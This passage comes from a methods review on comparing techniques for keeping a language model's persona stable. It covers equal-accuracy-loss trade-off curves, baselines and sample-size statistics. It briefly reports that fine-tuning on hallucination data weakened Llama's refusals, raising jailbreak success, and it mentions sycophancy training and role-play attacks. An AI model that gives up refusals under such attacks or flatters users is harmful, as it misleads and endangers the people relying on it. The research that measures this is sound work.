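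Those changes improved safety, but part of the improvement may have come from undoing damage caused by the training data. With no steering, attacks on Llama succeeded 61% of the time after training on the hallucination data and 8% after training on the sycophancy data, so the hallucination data had probably weakened the model's refusals. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, attacks succeeded slightly more often on one test, while compliance with unsafe requests fell on another. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while safety did not change on a second test and improved on a third. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

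## How can control methods be compared fairly?

The fairest way to compare control methods is to adjust each one until they all lower task performance by the same amount, then see which keeps the persona best. Comparing them at their usual settings, such as a split-softmax exponent of 0.5 and a guidance strength of 3, can mislead because the settings are on unrelated scales. Only one published study seems to have compared reminders, guidance and increased attention at the same loss of task performance, and it used a single model from 2023.

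### An invented example

Suppose a Socratic tutor controlled only by its system prompt answers 60% of maths questions correctly and scores 0.50 out of 1 for persona consistency. Its developers try two control methods, each at three strengths. All the figures here are invented.

| Accuracy lost | Persona score, method A | Persona score, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.60 | 0.66 (default setting) |
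| 2 points | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 4 points | 0.74 (default setting) | 0.78 |

At equal accuracy loss, B has the higher persona score in every row. To reach a persona score of 0.66, A loses two points of accuracy and B loses one. A scores higher at the default settings, with 0.74 against 0.66, but its default lowers accuracy by four points, while B's lowers it by one.

Plotting persona consistency against task performance at each strength gives a trade-off curve for each method. Here B's curve is above A's throughout. Real curves can cross, in which case the better method depends on how much accuracy the developers are willing to lose. In practice, two methods also rarely lose exactly the same amount of accuracy, so researchers need to test several strengths and estimate the values in between.

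A curve shows only the drawback plotted on its axis. Two methods could reduce accuracy by the same amount while one of them also doubles the computation, as guidance does, or fills the context with reminders.

### The 2024 comparison

Li and colleagues drew curves of this kind for three methods on Llama 2 70B, in its chat version. They treated the drop in MMLU accuracy as a budget, and argued that methods should be compared on stability only when they cause similar drops. Each method had one adjustable strength:

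- Prompt repetition inserted the system prompt before each user message with a probability between 0 and 1.
- Guidance contrasted the model's predictions with and without the system prompt, at strengths from 1 upwards.
- Split-softmax raised attention to the system prompt by an amount that depended on its exponent.

To save computation, the experiment used one system prompt from each of the five categories. The agent received one prompt and the simulated user a different one, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs. Each conversation had 16 turns, or eight rounds, and the persona score was the agent's average probe score over all rounds. To measure any loss in task performance, the agent answered MMLU questions at the fourth turn of a sampled conversation it had held under the method, and its accuracy was compared with its accuracy without the method.

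With all three methods, accuracy fell as stability rose. For a given loss of accuracy, split-softmax was at least as stable as the other two. It roughly matched prompt repetition at small losses, without using extra context, and was more stable at larger ones.

The ranking also depended on the round. When the three methods were set to cause similar losses, guidance worked very well in the first round but less well after that. Split-softmax did better than prompt repetition early in the conversation but worse later. An average over eight rounds hides this difference, which would matter to someone choosing a method for hour-long tutoring sessions.

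In the round-by-round results, the drop in MMLU was "around the value of 0.5", and the text and captions give no unit. The unit is almost certainly percentage points, because a drop of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 would take even a score of 70% down to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A loss of half a percentage point would be very small, so the number of questions matters a great deal, but the paper does not give it.

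### How far can the 2024 result be trusted?

The study used only five system prompts, and each was the agent's prompt in four of the 20 pairs, so one prompt that suited split-softmax unusually well could have shifted the average. The error bars on the round-by-round plot show one standard deviation, which measures how much the scores varied, not how precisely the study estimated each method's average.

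The fourth turn was also early to measure the loss in task performance. The paper counts each message as a turn, so this would be the agent's second reply. By then, prompt repetition had inserted at most two copies of the system prompt, compared with up to eight by the end. Split-softmax also intervenes more strongly as the prompt's share of attention shrinks. Both methods may therefore have reduced task performance more in later turns, which still counted toward their stability scores.

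Some of the measured loss may not have been damage. Several of the prompts set the language or format of the agent's answers, and the agent might have lost marks on MMLU just by following such a prompt more strictly. MMLU could also have missed real damage, since Izawa and colleagues later found that steering can make a model's writing incoherent without changing its MMLU score.

There appears to be no published repeat of this three-way comparison on a newer model. The nearest later study is by Robinette and colleagues, who compared corrective messages with an attention method called Instruction Guided Attention. It runs attention separately over the instruction and over everything else, then mixes the results:

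output = 0.6 × (instruction result) + 0.4 × (result for everything else)

This method holds the instruction's share of attention at 0.6, six times SpotLight's usual target, however long the conversation gets. In Gemma 2 27B, it raised obedience after an inserted mistake from 46% to 83%, compared with 78% for repeating the rule and 79% for summarizing the conversation. In Gemma 7B, it lowered obedience from 57% to 41%, mainly because of "punts", apparently replies that avoid the request.

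With results for only one mixing weight, we can't tell whether the method is unsuitable for Gemma 7B or was applied too strongly. A trade-off curve across several weights could have answered this. It would also have needed a measure of whether the replies were correct, and the main results cover only obedience.

### What the main studies compared

The table shows how the main studies set up their comparisons. The last three did not vary the strength of a control method, but they provide useful baselines.

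| Study | Persona measure | Task measure | Baseline | Rule for choosing control strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Programs that score probe answers | MMLU at the fourth turn | System prompt only | Several strengths, compared at equal MMLU loss |
| Guardieiro and colleagues | Success measure for each task | Fluency and relevance | No instruction; instruction only | Highest success on separate examples, with fluency of at least 1 out of 2 |
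| Dong and colleagues | Format rules, refusals, weak student's errors | Strong student's accuracy, questions accepted in its field | System prompt only | Results at set strengths on the test questions |
| *The Assistant Axis* | Harmful replies to role-play attacks | IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, EQ-Bench | Model without capping | Best trade-off on the same attacks and tests |
| Leins and colleagues | Symptom ratings by judge models | None | Persona prompt, no reminders | Fixed schedule, or a set amount of drift |
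| Robinette and colleagues | Program-checked rules | None in the main results | No corrective message | One fixed mixing weight |
| Ding and colleagues | Judge's score for the default manner | Format rules, next coding command | Filler text of equal length | One anchor text |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Judge's ratings, questions about the character | General instructions, IFBench, refusals | No persona, same dialogue | No control method |
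| Ji and colleagues | Judge's checklist | Program-checked rules, expert depth | Same request without the role | No control method |
| Hu and colleagues | None | MMLU, MT-Bench | No persona | A gate that turns the persona off |

Only Li and colleagues compared methods at equal loss of task performance. Guardieiro and colleagues used a similar but weaker rule, which set a minimum level of fluency. Under that rule, a method can win with barely acceptable prose against one whose prose is much more fluent.

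Results from different rows can't be plotted on one curve, because almost every study measured both the persona and the task differently. The choice of task measure can also hide side effects. Handa and colleagues supplemented MMLU, a knowledge test, with tests of agent performance (GAIA) and demographic bias (BBQ), which could reveal effects that MMLU alone would miss.

### Separating the costs

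A fair comparison needs several baselines, because a drop in accuracy can come from the persona, the control method or the extra text. In another invented example, a tutor model gets these scores on the same maths questions at the same point in a conversation:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No persona | 64% |
| Persona prompt only | 60% |
| Persona prompt and neutral messages as long as the reminders | 59% |
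| Persona prompt and reminders | 57% |

The persona prompt lowers the score by four points. Adding reminders lowers it by another three, but adding any text of that length lowers it by one, so the content of the reminders accounts for two. If a study had only the first and last rows, the reminders would appear to cause the whole seven-point drop. A study with only the second and last rows would not measure the drop from the persona prompt.

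Methods that add no text need a different control, such as an equally large change elsewhere in the model. Guardieiro and colleagues included random activation steering for this reason.

A fair comparison also needs to account for the conversation history. Robinette and colleagues built histories in which the earlier replies all obeyed a rule, all broke it, or were left unaltered. At 50 turns, the question-and-answer versions averaged between 4,693 and 4,865 tokens, so length could not explain much of the difference in obedience between them. They also tested histories that never mentioned the rule. When the earlier replies had followed the rule, including the instruction made little difference to obedience in the two smaller models. Without a baseline that omits the instruction but keeps the earlier replies, a control method could get credit for obedience that came from copying those replies.

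A mismatched baseline can make a loss look much larger than it is. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, combined formatting rules from IFEval with ordinary test questions, and used programs to check both the rules and the answers. The headline result is that o4-mini's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 93% with one problem and no rule to 27% with three problems in one prompt, a rule and a reminder of it. With one problem, a rule and a reminder, o4-mini scored 86%, so the matched loss is about 7 points rather than 66.

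The two extra problems can't fully explain the 27%, because o4-mini scored 54% when the prompt contained five. The scoring may have contributed, because the program took the last number in a reply as the answer, which is risky when a reply contains several answers.

Mittal's results for reminders have a similar problem. Adding a test question to an IFEval prompt lowered obedience to between 67% and 88%, depending on the model and the question. The version with a closing reminder raised it to between 90% and 100%, but it also dropped the original IFEval task, such as writing an essay, and gave the rule a prominent heading. The lighter workload and clearer instruction may therefore account for part of the improvement.

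### How small a loss can a test detect?

A test samples from all the questions that researchers could have asked, so a score partly depends on luck. If a model gets a fraction p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

*The Assistant Axis* used 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions. If a model scores 60% on 1,400 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,400), or about 1.3 percentage points.

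The difference between two separate scores includes the uncertainty of both. Its standard error is 1.3 × √2, or about 1.8 points, and its 95% confidence interval extends about 3.6 points either way. If a model scored 60% both with and without a control method, that would be weak evidence that the method doesn't reduce accuracy, because it could still have lowered the model's true accuracy by two or three points.

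The other tests in that study were smaller, with 1,000 questions for GSM8K, 541 for IFEval and 171 for EQ-Bench. The same calculation gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for Qwen's two-point gain on GSM8K under capping, so the gain could easily be luck.

Researchers can do much better by pairing, which means giving both versions of the model the same questions and looking at which answers changed. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, then add almost nothing to the uncertainty. The calculation is

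difference = (answers gained − answers lost) / n

standard error ≈ √(answers gained + answers lost) / n

Suppose a control method makes a model lose 63 of its correct answers on 1,400 questions and gain 35 new ones. Its accuracy falls by 28/1,400, or 2.0 points, with a standard error of √98 / 1,400, or 0.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is 0.6 to 3.4 points, which excludes zero. Treating the scores with and without the control method as independent would give an interval from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 1.6.

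Pairing helps less when a model's answers are unstable. If 420 answers had changed instead of 98, the standard error would have been 1.5 points. This is a realistic worry because Guerra-Solano and Li found that small changes to the prompt often altered which questions Qwen2.5-7B got right, even when its overall accuracy barely moved.

To measure a difference to within one percentage point either way, with accuracy near 60%, researchers would need about 18,400 questions for each version without pairing, more than the 14,042 in all of MMLU. With pairing, about 2,700 would be enough if 7% of answers changed.

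In their 2024 comparison, Li and colleagues appear to have matched three methods at a half-point loss on MMLU. Even if they used every MMLU question, the standard error of the difference between two unpaired scores near 60% would be about 0.6 points, slightly more than that loss. Unless pairing made their estimates much more precise, the three methods' real losses could have differed noticeably.

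Persona scores have sampling error as well, and a large number of ratings can hide it. Leins and colleagues collected 604,800 ratings of individual symptoms, but these came from 1,200 conversations, or 200 for each method. Ratings from the same conversation tend to be correlated, so the number of conversations is a better guide to precision. Every conversation also used one of two descriptions of a student with ADHD. The study can therefore estimate the effect on those two personas quite precisely, but it provides little evidence about how much the effect would vary across others.

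Before claiming that a method does no harm, researchers should state the largest loss they would accept. They can then check whether the whole confidence interval is within that limit, as Ding and colleagues did when they concluded that compaction had not changed the drift gap.

### Choosing settings on the test questions

A method also looks better than it is when researchers use the same questions to choose its settings and to report its results. Suppose ten settings all have a true accuracy of 60%, and luck typically moves each score by 1.3 points. If the luck is independent, the best of the ten will score about 62% on average, but only 60% on new questions. In practice, researchers usually test the settings on the same questions, so the settings share some of the luck and the exaggeration is smaller. But a method with ten settings still has an advantage over one with a single setting.

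*The Assistant Axis* has this problem. Lu and colleagues compared combinations of four cap levels and three layer-range widths, at several depths in the model. They ranked the combinations by adding up the percentage changes on the four tests, so a gain on one test could cancel a loss on another, and the 171 questions of EQ-Bench counted as much as the 1,400 of MMLU-Pro.

A paper's headline gains can also come from different configurations, so that no single one achieves them all. In their abstract, Dong and colleagues report gains of up to 8.5 points on format rules, 45 points in refusals and 13 points on Prompt-Steering, a test of how far statements in the prompt shift a model's expressed views. In their tables, the 8.5-point gain is for Llama-3.1-8B at strength 1, the 45-point gain matches the result for the same model at strength 3 with a different contrasting prompt, and the 13-point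 gain is for Qwen-2.5-7B at strength 2.

Guardieiro and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing settings on one set of examples and reporting results on another. To combine their approach with equal-loss comparison, researchers would use the first set to find the strength at which each method lowers accuracy by, say, one point, then measure both the persona and the accuracy again on the second. The second set should include new personas as well as new questions, since a developer will usually want to control a persona the researchers never tested.
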